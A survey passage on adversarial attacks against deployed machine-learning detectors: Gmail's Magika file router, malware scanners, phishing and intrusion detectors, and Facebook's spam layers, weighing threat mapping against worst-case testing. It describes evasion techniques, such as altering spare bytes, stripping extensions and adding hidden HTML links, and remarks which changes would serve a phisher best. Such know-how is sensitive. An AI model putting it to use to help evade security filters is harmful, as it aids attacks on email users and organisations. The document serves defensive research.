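Without any trade-off, the last row could have reached 91.4% on digits and 71.0% on photographs. Covering both kinds of change fell short of those figures by 7.6 and 5.3 points, while leaving one out removed nearly all the protection. This is good evidence for mapping, because the designers had to know that rotations belonged in the action space before they could train against them. But training time grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, so designers can't include every kind.

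Some protection carries over between attacks. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against $\ell_1$ changes classified 53.4% of images correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise, compared with 0% for an undefended network and 71.0% for one trained against that noise. Less protection carried over in the other direction. When the attacker could choose between the two norms, the $\ell_1$-trained network scored 53.1% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained one only 16.4%, so a designer who had picked $\ell_\infty$ for convenience would have lost most of the benefit.

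Attackers can also combine moves. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixtures in which the attacker used, for example, 40% of the permitted rotation and shift and 60% of the permitted noise. These mixtures reduced the accuracy of the digit network trained on both from 83.8% to 62.6%, and that of the photograph network from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing two norms reduced accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. A designer who anticipated both noise and rotations but assumed attackers would use only one at a time would therefore have overestimated the digit network's accuracy by 21 points.

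Training against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes together produced an MNIST network that got only about half the digits right, partly because of the threshold in its first layer. Below the threshold, a small change to a pixel has no effect on the loss, so the gradient doesn't show an attack that a larger change would work. The training procedure relied on attacks that follow the gradient and rewarded the network for making them fail. The damaging inputs still existed, and attacks that only submitted inputs and observed the labels found them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Because of it, even training against the right action space can produce a false result if the search is too weak.

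### Attacks missing from the training list

Designers can't train a defence on every possible attack, so researchers have also tested defences on attacks deliberately left out of training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) assembled a varied set of attacks on ImageNet classifiers, four of them new, and found that existing defences gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". They argue that attackers are unlikely to limit themselves to small norm-bounded changes or to keep using the same attack. Now that the new attacks are published, designers can train on them too, and if they do, the test no longer measures robustness to unforeseen attacks.

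Later work looks for design choices that improve robustness in general. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained image networks, adapted to six tasks while being trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes of at most 4/255. The researchers tested each network against changes in that norm and two others, and on eleven ordinary distortions such as blur, snow and compression. Convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, often did best if they had been pretrained on a large labelled collection, even though attention-based designs are now more popular. This result is useful to a designer who does not know which attacks to expect, but the tests all came from earlier published work and did not include rotations or freely chosen backgrounds.

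More training data improves robustness to some attacks much more than others. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that models trained on more pictures became much harder to fool with paintings and other artistic versions of objects, but improved far less against noise, blur and weather effects. The improvement against changed backgrounds and geometric patterns covering part of the picture was in between. The suggested explanation is that large collections contain plenty of art but few deliberately degraded photographs. If so, the extra data helps partly because it happens to contain examples of the attack.

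The clearest recent test of whether defences transfer to other attacks is *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, in which Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam classifiers on some ways of disguising a text message and tested them on others. They used only disguises that survive delivery over a real phone network. Protection carried over almost completely to disguises of the same type as those in training. It dropped sharply for homoglyphs, which are characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes, such as the Cyrillic "а".

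That result also affects how people should run the held-out tests that Gilmer and colleagues recommend. If a tester trains a classifier on swapped letters and holds out deleted letters, the classifier may well pass, and the tester may conclude that it generalises. Holding out homoglyphs could lead to the opposite conclusion about the same classifier. The tester has to judge which moves are really different from those used in training, which requires some knowledge of the action space.

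*Provable Adversarial Detection* (October 2026) describes a possible counterexample, a detector that looks for signs of tampering in an image. After training on two attack methods, it separated attacked from ordinary images with 93.5% to 97.5% accuracy on four methods it hadn't seen, and missed at most 2% of the attacked images. A rival detector did slightly better on one of the four. Detectors like these might pick up something that many optimised attacks have in common, which would reduce the need for a list of attacks.

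The published figures fit a test with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary images, in which the detector wrongly flagged between 5% and 11% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if only one image in a thousand came from an attacker, about 98 or 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. Success on these four methods also doesn't show how the detector would perform against images designed to fool both it and the classifier.

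### The argument for mapping first

Gilmer and colleagues don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it comes to roughly this:

1. A defence protects mainly against the changes its designers assumed.
2. It often costs accuracy on other inputs.
3. A model that can't resist a simple attacker can't resist a sophisticated one with the same moves.
4. So people who want to secure a system should find out what moves its attackers have before choosing a defence, and should deal with simple, likely attacks early.

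The experiments mostly support the first premise, if "the changes its designers assumed" includes similar ones. Protection carried over well between related text disguises and partly from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_\infty$ noise, but hardly at all from noise to rotations. The second premise holds for many defences against norm-bounded changes, but not for every defence, since training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts did not reduce accuracy on untouched ImageNet photographs.

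The third premise is true by the containment rule, but the same rule also supports the worst-case side, since a defence that held throughout a very large action space would stop the simple attackers too. The premise does justify running quick tests early. If a model fails after ten random rotations, it has failed against everyone who can rotate a picture, and there is no point in spending weeks on a sophisticated attack to confirm it.

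The argument also depends on designers learning enough about attackers' moves in time for it to be useful, a premise that Gilmer and colleagues leave mostly unstated. They admit that the set of content-preserving changes to images was still largely unexplored. Rough knowledge of these changes may be enough, and a defender who waits for complete knowledge will never build anything. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against both noise and rotations owed most of its protection to a designer knowing one additional fact about the attacker.

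### The case for starting with the worst attacker

Someone who prefers worst-case evaluation can object that attackers change what they do when a defence makes it worthwhile. If a filter learns last year's misspellings, spammers can switch to homoglyphs, which the designer could not have predicted from last year's spam. Observed attacks prove that certain moves are possible, but they don't limit what people will try next. A defender who plans for the strongest plausible attacker doesn't have to guess the next move, provided that the assumed action space includes it.

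Secrecy is poor protection because models leak, companies ship them inside apps, and attackers train their own copies. A system that is safe only because attackers don't know how it works may suddenly stop being safe without its owner noticing. Testing with white-box access shows the owner what would happen if attackers learned how the system works.

In a passage that Gilmer and colleagues quote at length, Huang and co-authors advise designers to assume that they can keep very little secret, but warn that the analysis becomes too pessimistic if it assumes an attacker who knows more than is realistic. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the classifier exactly and work out the best attack. If no real attacker could do that, the designer may give up accuracy, or reject a useful system, to prevent an attack that won't happen. Huang and co-authors therefore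 want designers to work out what a realistic attacker can know and how much difference that knowledge makes.

There is also a scientific argument for studying a small, artificial problem, which is that people can measure progress on it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, give this as their reason for using a norm limit. They say that realistic attackers would probably do something else, and that their defence isn't yet enough to secure a real system. Goodfellow had hoped since 2014 that a solution to the small problem would extend to others. By 2018 he and his co-authors accepted that the best solutions mostly optimised the score directly and didn't seem to extend to other threat models.

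Even the measurements proved unreliable. Kannan and colleagues trained a network to give similar logits (the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities) to an ordinary image and an attacked copy of it, hoping it would learn what the two have in common. On ImageNet, with each pixel changed by at most 16/255 and the attacker aiming for a particular wrong label, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for a network with the usual training against attacked images and 0.7% for an undefended network.

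Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the released code and let the attack search for longer. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps in their ImageNet tests. Raising the number of steps in the released code from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably, and allowing up to 1,000 reduced it to 0.6%. The attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time. The defence had made the loss bumpier around each image, which slowed the search but didn't remove the damaging inputs. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from different models, which they hadn't released.

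The action space was the same in both tests, and only the effort differed. So describing that space correctly wouldn't have prevented this mistake, and people who describe it first still need to search it thoroughly. To build an adaptive attack, they start from the particular defence and look for what its designers overlooked, such as a threshold, a bumpy loss or a detector that an attacker can fool along with the classifier. In recent years, adaptive attacks have also defeated several published language-model defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of prompts.

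The worst-case side is therefore right about how to test a defence, but less convincing about which inputs to test. Even an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited computing time will never try rotating a photograph if the search covers only changes of at most 16/255 per pixel.

### How often an attacker has to be present

Goodfellow's co-authors on the 2018 critique suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors cover a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow thinks that volume is usually irrelevant compared with how easily attackers can find and reuse the errors.

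His example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that replaces an image $x$ with

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Each starting image gives one attacked image. Together these images fill no volume, as a line on paper covers no area. Yet most undefended models get them wrong with very high probability, and anyone who has the formula and the model's gradients can produce one immediately. A defence that corrected only these errors would leave the total volume of errors unchanged but still take a very convenient method away from attackers.

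For the same reason, Goodfellow would choose a defence by the share $q$ of inputs that comes from attackers. He considers it too optimistic, in most cases, to assume that attackers are never present, and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. A plot by Kannan and colleagues, which the critique reprints, compares the overall accuracy of three ImageNet models as $q$ rises. The undefended model is best until attackers supply 7.1% of the inputs, and logit pairing is best from there on. The usual training against attacked images beats logit pairing on ordinary images and the undefended model on attacked ones, but at every value of $q$ one of the other two has higher overall accuracy.

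In Goodfellow's formula, a threshold of 7.1% means that logit pairing gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy on attacked images for each point it lost on ordinary ones. If the plot used the published accuracies of 27.9% and 0.7%, the gain was 27.2 points and the loss about 2.1. The retest by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye removes nearly all of that gain, at least for the released model. If one point remained, attackers would have to supply about two thirds of the inputs before the defence raised overall accuracy, and with no gain it never would.

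The threshold also depends on what attackers do, and the plot assumes a ten-step $\ell_\infty$ attack. Logit pairing is the worse choice against test-set attackers at every value of $q$, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and its value against people who rotate pictures is unknown. Goodfellow's method is a sensible way to weigh a defence's benefits against its drawbacks, and he notes that one could draw the same plot for other threat models. But whoever draws it has to know which moves attackers will use, so he needs an account of those moves as much as his co-authors do.

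The value of $q$ is also hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the model. Attackers reuse and share the errors they find, so a weak model attracts more attacks than a strong one. Suppose attackers would supply 3% of the inputs to the defended model but 20% to the undefended one. A designer who measured 3% while running the defended model would conclude from the 7.1% threshold that the defence wasn't worth having and remove it. The attackers' share would soon rise to 20%.

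## Tests of realistic attacks on working detection systems

In most experiments so far, researchers attacked one model on its own. A working detection system also has blocklists, fixed rules and other models, and outsiders usually see very little of it. These extra parts can stop an attack that would have fooled the model, but they can also be easier to fool than the model.

### The model that sorts Gmail's attachments

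Running the most thorough malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive for Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with three stages. A fast check first looks for signatures, which are known features of existing malware. If it finds none, a router identifies the attachment's file type, such as a PDF or Windows program, and sends it to a scanner that specialises in detecting malware in that type.

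One of Gmail's routers was Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public. It reads 1,536 bytes of a file (512 each from the beginning, middle and end) and estimates how likely the file is to belong to each of 113 types. Magika doesn't judge whether a file is harmful, but an attacker who makes it misclassify a malicious PDF as another type gets the file sent to a scanner that doesn't check for PDF malware. The attacker then never has to fool the PDF scanner, which is much harder to fool.

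Gmail used the same parameters that Google had published, so anyone who guessed this had white-box access. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, checked their guess by sending files through Gmail and comparing the results with the public model's.

Their attacker could change only bytes that the file doesn't need, such as comments, names and descriptive text, so that the file still opened and did its damage. In most common formats, more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes can usually be changed this way. In a test on 1,130 files of all 113 types, changing 5 bytes misled Magika about 90% of the time when the researchers ignored the format rules. When they obeyed the rules, on seven common formats, they needed to change 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with more changes they reached 100%. The only files they confirmed still worked as malware were those in their Gmail demonstration.

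These percentages measure how often the attack fooled Magika. The evidence that the attack works against Gmail as a whole is a single PDF. Gmail refused attachments ending in ".exe" and seemed to send anything ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's result, so the team removed the extension. To get past the signature check, they chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products missed. They then altered it to mislead older file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered the file to a second account they controlled.

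The recipient could open the file normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux. On some other systems, the attacker might have had to persuade the victim to restore the file extension.

One delivered file shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work or whether any criminal had tried it. Nasr and colleagues say that Gmail would have caught the PDF without the alterations, but they don't report a test in which only the extension was removed, so it's hard to say how much the altered bytes contributed.

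### Gmail's new defence

The team then looked for a way to train a private model for Gmail that attackers couldn't copy using the public one. They assumed an attacker would know the design and the training code, collect similar data, and train substitute models.

When the same network was retrained from a different random start, an attacker with one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with about 90% for an attacker with the real parameters. But an attacker who trained several substitutes and searched for changes that fooled all of them regained most of the lost success. Secretly shifting the positions of the bytes that the model reads worked better, but an attacker who trained enough substitutes with shifted positions could still succeed more than 90% of the time. Training on attacked files protected the model only up to the number of changed bytes used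 in training, and training with 15 changed bytes cut accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

The defence Google deployed scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model processes them, using one round of AES, a standard encryption method. A substitute trained with another key receives differently scrambled bytes, so a change that makes it misclassify a file seldom does the same to Gmail's model. More rounds would scramble the bytes more thoroughly but lower the model's accuracy, because it has to learn from the scrambled bytes. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 substitutes and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

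The fall from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes reflects both the scrambling and the attacker's loss of access to the real parameters. A real attacker could also change more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues say that a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as useful to an attacker if it still does its damage, and that they count bytes to help compare defences. With enough bytes to change, even random changes can fool the defended model. An attacker who stole the key or could send Gmail a very large number of test files might also succeed. The team wanted only to make the router hard enough to fool that attackers would do better to try something else.

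### Whether the attacker needed gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers don't compute gradients, and Gilmer and colleagues argued that attackers usually have an easier method. Nasr and colleagues present Gmail as a case where the attacker should use gradients, because disguising the malware itself would take more work.

In an appendix, though, they accept that an attacker might not need gradients. This attacker would make random changes, keep the version that misleads the model most, and repeat. They don't give a success rate for random search against the original model, so the paper doesn't show whether gradients were necessary.

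The attack probably didn't need gradients. Magika reads 1,536 bytes, and each can take 255 other values, so there are about 392,000 ways to change one byte. An attacker with a copy of the model could try them all. Before the team imposed the format rules, more than half of the files needed fewer than three changes. The team's own method was also partly random, since it used the gradient to pick promising changes and then tested a random selection of them on the model. Gradients probably saved a lot of computing time, but the attacker's main advantage was having a copy of the model, because nobody could see or limit the tests.

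### Windows malware

Researchers have also attacked malware scanners directly. Windows programs contain parts that the operating system ignores, including most of a header left over from the 1980s, and have room for extra content. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) made changes in these places, which do not affect how the program behaves.

One attack copied material from harmless programs into malware and used the detector's responses to choose what to copy. It evaded a decision-tree detector after 10 to 500 queries, whereas earlier attacks had typically needed tens of thousands. The added material averaged 700 kilobytes. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a later comparison of Windows malware detectors, also allows its attackers 500 queries.

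Demetrio and colleagues ran the detector on their own computer, where an attacker can easily make 500 queries. To see whether the result carried over to commercial products, they altered a sample of the Petya ransomware to fool this local detector and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus products. On VirusTotal, 59 products had detected the original and 40 detected the altered version.

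About a third of the products that knew this malware missed it after an attack designed for a different detector. Demetrio and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same attack succeeded with many other programs. They don't compare the attack with adding the same amount of meaningless data, so some of the 19 products may have failed only because the file no longer matched a stored signature.

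All these changes affect what a scanner finds in the file before the program runs. Security software that monitors the running program would record the same behaviour as before. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors of this second kind, which classify a program by the sequence of calls it makes to Windows. The attack inserts extra calls, and the altered malware kept its original function in 89% of cases. The true share may be higher, because some programs behave differently from one run to the next even when unaltered.

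### Phishing pages

The easy edits tested in *SpacePhish* had mixed results, partly because the phisher got no feedback. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) gave the phisher feedback and more kinds of edit, 16 in all. These edits change a page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, without changing how the page looks or works. Examples include adding hidden links and disguising a script.

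After each query, the attacker saw the detector's confidence that the page was phishing, and kept a change if the confidence fell. Eleven of the changes do all they can in one application. The other five can help again when repeated, so the attacker tried each of those in five rounds. That makes

$$11 + 5 \times 5 = 36$$

queries per page.

The team tested six detectors on 100 phishing pages, with each detector set to flag 1% of legitimate pages by mistake. The detectors caught between 72% and 97% of the unaltered pages. When the attacker added 50 hidden links without using feedback from the detectors, one detector caught only 33% of the pages, but the others still caught between 51% and 96%. After the full attack, which needed about 30 queries, none of the six detectors caught any of the pages.

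Montaruli and colleagues assumed that this attacker knew nothing about the detectors. But they designed the changes around 22 HTML features that published detectors often use, and all six detectors used those features. A company whose detector used other features might have done better. The researchers left tests on commercial detectors to future work.

Other defences might also have stopped these pages. Since the changes leave a page looking the same, they would not help against a detector that compares its appearance with the real bank's site. The page could also end up on a blocklist. And unless phishers have their own copy of the detector, they have to send 36 versions of the page to somebody else's scanner, whose operator might notice. Montaruli and colleagues mention that attackers could get around some of these obstacles by querying public scanning services, or by using a substitute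 model when the target gives no score.

### The dispute over intrusion detection

A network intrusion detector watches an organisation's traffic and alerts its administrators when something looks like an attack. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, first posted in 2023, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argue that researchers have greatly overstated how easily attackers can evade such detectors.

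Their main reason is that an outsider gets no feedback, because the alerts go to the administrators. The attacker also usually doesn't know which features the detector computes from the traffic. Some features depend on how the victim's machines reply, so the attacker can't set them. Careless edits to the packets (the small units in which data travels) can break the connection or make the attack harmless. They add that an attacker who could read the detector's output would already have so much control over the network that evading a classifier would hardly matter.

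They reviewed attacks published since 2022 and found three approaches that might work in practice.

| What the attacker changes | What the attacker learns from the detector | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to some packets | Nothing | The padding may make the traffic easier to detect |
| Varies packet lengths, timing and ports | Indirect signs, such as response times and processor load | The signs are unreliable, and collecting them takes a long time on the network |
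| Adjusts the duration, number of packets and amount of data | Nothing; the attacker trains a substitute | The attacker has half of the target's training data |

elShehaby and Matrawy don't give success rates for these attacks, but they say that all three could be dangerous. Their claim is therefore weaker than their title suggests.

They also tested whether regular retraining protects a detector. They gave an attacker full knowledge of three detectors on one day, then used the same attack method after one and two daily retrainings, still with the first day's gradients. The retraining data contained no attacked examples. The table gives the share of malicious traffic that each detector caught under one of the gradient attacks.

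| Detector | No attack | Attack on the same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The paper emphasises that every detector recovered to over 90% accuracy. That average includes harmless traffic, which the researchers also altered, though a real attacker would have no reason to. After two days, the fully connected network still missed about one in seven malicious connections, compared with almost none before the attack.

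The attacker in this test also didn't try to keep up with the retraining. In the Gmail experiments, an attacker who trained several substitutes regained most of the success lost to a single retraining. That might work less well here, because daily retraining brings in new data as well as a new random start, and an outsider can't easily collect similar traffic. Retraining probably helps most when the attacker can't build good substitutes. As elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge, it offers no particular protection against an attacker who pads packets at random.

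elShehaby and Matrawy take their argument further in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), which calls gradient attacks impractical in network intrusion detection and concludes that resource-intensive defences against them bring little benefit. They tested about 2,200 combinations of network design and attack settings and recommend a small network with about 30 features. When attacks made the largest changes tested, they fooled this network less than 30% of the time, compared with more than half the time for comparable deeper networks, even though the researchers had trained the deeper networks on adversarial examples.

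The white-box attacker in these tests was deliberately stronger than any that elShehaby and Matrawy consider realistic. By the containment rule, the results would carry over to weaker attackers if the tests had found the worst inputs. But all the attacks followed gradients, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute part of the small network's advantage to gradient masking, so an attacker who doesn't use gradients might do better. They think real attackers are more likely to make blind changes than to compute gradients, so tests of blind changes would have been more relevant to their recommendation.

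### Why Gmail's router was easier to attack

The Gmail result doesn't refute the claim about intrusion detectors, because the attackers were in very different positions.

| | Gmail's router before the new defence | Gmail's router afterwards | A typical intrusion detector, according to elShehaby and Matrawy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Public | Secret | Secret |
| What the model reads | 1,536 bytes at known positions | The same bytes, scrambled with a secret key | Features that the attacker has to guess |
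| Feedback to an outsider | Whether the email arrives | Whether the email arrives | None, except indirect signs |
| What the attacker controls | Spare bytes throughout much of the file | The same | Only one side of the conversation |

The public parameters probably mattered most. When Google made them private and scrambled the input, the attacker did much worse with the same permitted changes and feedback. Nasr and colleagues' tests of weaker defences show that secret parameters aren't enough if the attacker can train good substitute models. They protected Gmail much better once the key made those substitutes a poor guide to its model.

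Feedback seems to matter most when the attacker has no copy of the model. The phishing attack relied on a confidence score after every query, while the Gmail attacker could do nearly all the work offline and needed Gmail's response only to check the result.

The label "impractical" therefore depends on how an organisation obtains its intrusion detector. If it buys a standard product, an attacker may be able to buy the same one and experiment on it in private, which would supply much of the missing feedback. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that each customer sets up the product differently, so an attacker learns little about one installation by studying another, but their experiments don't test this. In the Gmail tests, small differences from the attacker's copy protected the real model only until the attacker trained more copies.

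## What attackers have been observed to do

Apruzzese and colleagues claim that real attackers don't compute gradients. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". To check this, the researchers assembled three case studies: Facebook's defences against spam, a commercial phishing detector and an evasion competition.

### Four layers of defence at Facebook

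Facebook's spam-detection system has four layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the system in a paper with a co-author from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

The first layer looks for automation, such as scripts that post at high speed. The second checks for fake or stolen accounts, which are the source of most abuse. The third looks at how the account behaves. Spammers earn very little per post on average, so they have to post far more than ordinary people do. Only the fourth examines the picture or the text, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack.

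A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. The system may then ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle that is hard for bots, or wait and see. The same post can get different responses at different times, for reasons the spammer doesn't control.

This means the spammer needs many more posts to test a change. In an invented example, suppose the content classifier passes 10% of a spammer's pictures, and adding a border would raise that to 20%. A spammer who could see the classifier's decisions would need about 200 posts of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Now suppose the other three layers together let through one post in eight, and the spammer sees only which posts survive all four. The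 two rates are then 1.25% and 2.5%, and the spammer needs about 1,800 posts of each version. The first and third layers check for posting at that volume.

The first three layers are less useful against the harasser in the earlier photo-filter example, who has an ordinary account and only a few pictures to post. Such a person may face only the content classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small-scale and come from real users. They accept that a spammer who posts rarely and imitates ordinary users is also harder to catch, but think few will bother, because the posts would earn too little to justify the effort.

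The case study explains why Facebook is harder to attack than a classifier in a laboratory. It doesn't report how much abuse each layer stops, so it doesn't show how often attackers succeed.

### A month of confusing phishing pages

The phishing detector examines screenshots of web pages with several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for input forms. The system gives each page a confidence score and sends the pages it is unsure about to human analysts. A phisher gets very little feedback, because the only way to test a page is to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it is blocklisted.

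Apruzzese and colleagues looked at pages from July 2022 that imitated the 40 websites phishers targeted most. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. They then independently worked out what had confused the detector in each case and met to settle disagreements.

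| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined several tactics. The most common ones stop software from reading the text in a picture, something phishers have done for decades. None of them requires a copy of the model. Cropping, blurring and stretching are the kind of simple transformation that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to test early.

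The other 4,500 or so pages confused the detector because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a brand's new logo. They showed no sign of being adversarial examples, and they outnumbered the pages that someone might have altered to evade the detector by about 45 to 1. The phishers behind them were doing much the same thing as someone making a test-set attack, whether they knew it or not.

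This is good evidence that phishers use simple tactics and that these tactics cause trouble for a commercial product. It is much weaker evidence that optimised attacks are rare, because the researchers examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. A very successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was legitimate, so the page would not have been in the sample. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, so a page with a nearly invisible change might have looked to them like an ordinary page that was hard for the detector to classify.

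Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients even for the 100 pages they studied, since only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made. In their conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Whether people fall for the altered pages

A phishing page earns nothing unless a visitor types in a password, so a change that evades the detector but makes visitors suspicious may not be worth making. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, with 470 people in two studies of equal size. Each person rated how legitimate 15 screenshots seemed, seven of which showed legitimate pages. The first study used unaltered phishing pages. The second included real phishing pages from the set of 100 and pages the researchers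 had altered to evade a detector they had trained.

| Phishing page | How often people recognised it |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers: typos | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers: extra images, visible password or new background | 50% to 56% |
| Altered by real phishers | 63% |

Typos made pages much easier to recognise as phishing, but the researchers' other three changes made no statistically detectable difference. People seldom noticed those changes even when they identified the page correctly. Only 3 of the 89 analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned it. Replacing a background changes far more pixels than misspelling a word, so here too the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people notice it.

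The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people who aren't expecting it would probably do worse. Yuan and colleagues mention an earlier study by Draganovic and co-authors that didn't warn its participants, but it had no unaltered phishing pages for comparison, so it couldn't show whether the alterations mattered.

The result for real phishers' pages is harder to interpret. Those pages weren't made by modifying the unaltered pages, which came from a dataset released in 2018, so the phishers may just have made less convincing pages. Yuan and colleagues also say the real pages bypassed the commercial detector, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues say only that the detector was uncertain about them.

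If we take the percentages at face value, unaltered pages deceived people 49% of the time and real phishers' altered pages did so 37% of the time. Since

$$\frac{0.49}{0.37} \approx 1.32,$$

a phisher gains from the alterations if they make a page at least a third more likely to get past the detector. Pages with typos deceived people only 15% of the time, so they would have to get past the detector more than three times as often. A phisher with a choice of evasive changes should therefore leave the spelling alone and change the background.

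### What expertise saved in a competition

The third case study gives a rough idea of how much work goes into an evasion, which the Facebook account and the phishing pages do not. In a 2021 competition, contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same but got past seven detectors. A page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a probability of phishing below 0.1. Contestants could submit as often as they liked, but the organisers used the number of queries to break ties in the number of evasions.

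Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The third-placed contestant worked alone and relied on knowledge of web pages, while the fourth-placed team probably automated its attack. Both had to beat 70 combinations of page and detector. The contestant used about 9 queries for each combination and the team used about 143, so expertise saved the contestant more than 9,000 queries in total.

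The winners, two researchers from the security company Kaspersky, used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant but took much longer. Nobody outside the team knows when they started, but if they worked throughout the competition, they spent 84 person-days on it, against at most 12 for the third-placed contestant. They also had the advantage of seeing the score they had to beat on a public leaderboard. They said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their minds when they saw how few the leader had used.

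A phisher would care more about time, money and the risk of getting caught than about using the fewest queries. If queries are free and nobody monitors them, an automated attack may be the cheapest because it needs little human effort. On a site like Facebook, nearly 10,000 automated queries would probably get the attacker blocked. Expertise is then worth more because it replaces queries the attacker can't make.

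Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2020 malware competition in which one group of contestants built detectors and another tried to evade them. The winning detector combined machine learning with signatures of known malware and a layer designed to counter attackers who send repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the submitted malware. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

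In both competitions, the detectors gave contestants a probability, far more feedback than the phishers of July 2022 had. The competitions show how skilled people attack when they have good conditions and a reason to try. Even then, simple methods that relied on expertise did very well.

### What incident collections leave out

Case studies cover only a few companies, so researchers have also searched public collections of incidents. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Their search for "evasion" returned two results, and their search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The researchers found no evidence that any real incident in the database involved adversarial examples or gradient computations.

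A keyword search can easily miss relevant cases, because a journalist writing about fraud may never use the term "adversarial machine learning". More fundamentally, people can only report attacks they notice. When a spam message gets past a filter, the recipient sees the message but doesn't know how the sender wrote it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, looked more closely at a smaller set of cases. Most came from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and the rest from well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks. They counted a case as "real-world" only if it happened outside academia and somebody intended harm. Few met this standard.

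| Case | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Malware passed as harmless after outsiders added text taken from the product's list of trusted software | Disclosed to the company |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a substitute model from information the filter adds to emails, and used it to evade the filter | Disclosed to the company |
| Face-recognition service | A badly configured web service exposed its code and training data | Disclosed to the company |
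| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Academic experiment |
| Patterned hat | A printed patch on a hat defeated face recognition | Academic experiment |
| Voice verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong speaker | Academic experiment |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks, and obtained 77 million dollars | Crime |
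| Google and Bing | Google presented evidence that Bing was copying its search results | Commercial dispute |

The tax fraud is the only clear case of criminals attacking a machine-learning system for profit. The fraudsters impersonated people using deepfakes, which are AI-generated images or video of real people. Nothing in the description suggests that they optimised their images against the face-recognition model. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of the fraud.

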